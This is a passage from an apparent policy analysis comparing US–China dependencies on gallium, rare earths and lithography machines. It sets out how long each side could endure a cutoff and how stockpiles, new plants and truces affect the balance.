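| US and allies on Chinese gallium | About two months, without extra stocks | Within a few years |
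| US and allies on Chinese rare earths and magnets | Weeks to months | Large new American magnet plant from 2028; most of the supply probably in the 2030s |
| China on foreign immersion machines | Several years, because it already has about 350 | Around 2029 to the mid-2030s |
| China on foreign EUV machines | Already cut off | 2030 at the earliest, perhaps after 2036 |

Gallium is the easiest of these dependencies to remove. A five-year American supply, about 100 tonnes, would cost $200 million even at $2,000 per kilogram, several times the price before the ban. That is less than the penalty Applied Materials paid in 2026 for illegal exports. In October 2025, the United States, Japan and Australia backed a plant in Western Australia that is meant to produce about 100 tonnes a year. China could slow stockpiling by approving only small shipments, and it reportedly warned foreign companies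 in 2025 not to build large stocks of rare earths.

Rare earths will take longer. After China cut shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan invested in the Australian producer Lynas and encouraged companies to use less. Japan still needed more than a decade to reduce China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to 60%. New plants also have to compete with low Chinese prices. In 2025, the Pentagon guaranteed the American company MP Materials a minimum price of nearly twice the market price for ten years, and bought shares to help it build the magnet plant due in 2028.

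These timelines favour temporary truces over permanent concessions on machines. Until the new plants open, the United States and its allies have more to lose from a sudden escalation, and each year of normal trade lets them add to their stockpiles and build more refineries. China also uses the time to develop its own machines, but it will probably need longer to produce its own lithography machines than the United States will need to build a gallium supply outside China.

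China could still retaliate even if other countries replaced its gallium and magnets. It stopped Honda's production line by holding back cheap chips packaged in Dongguan, which few governments had considered strategic goods.
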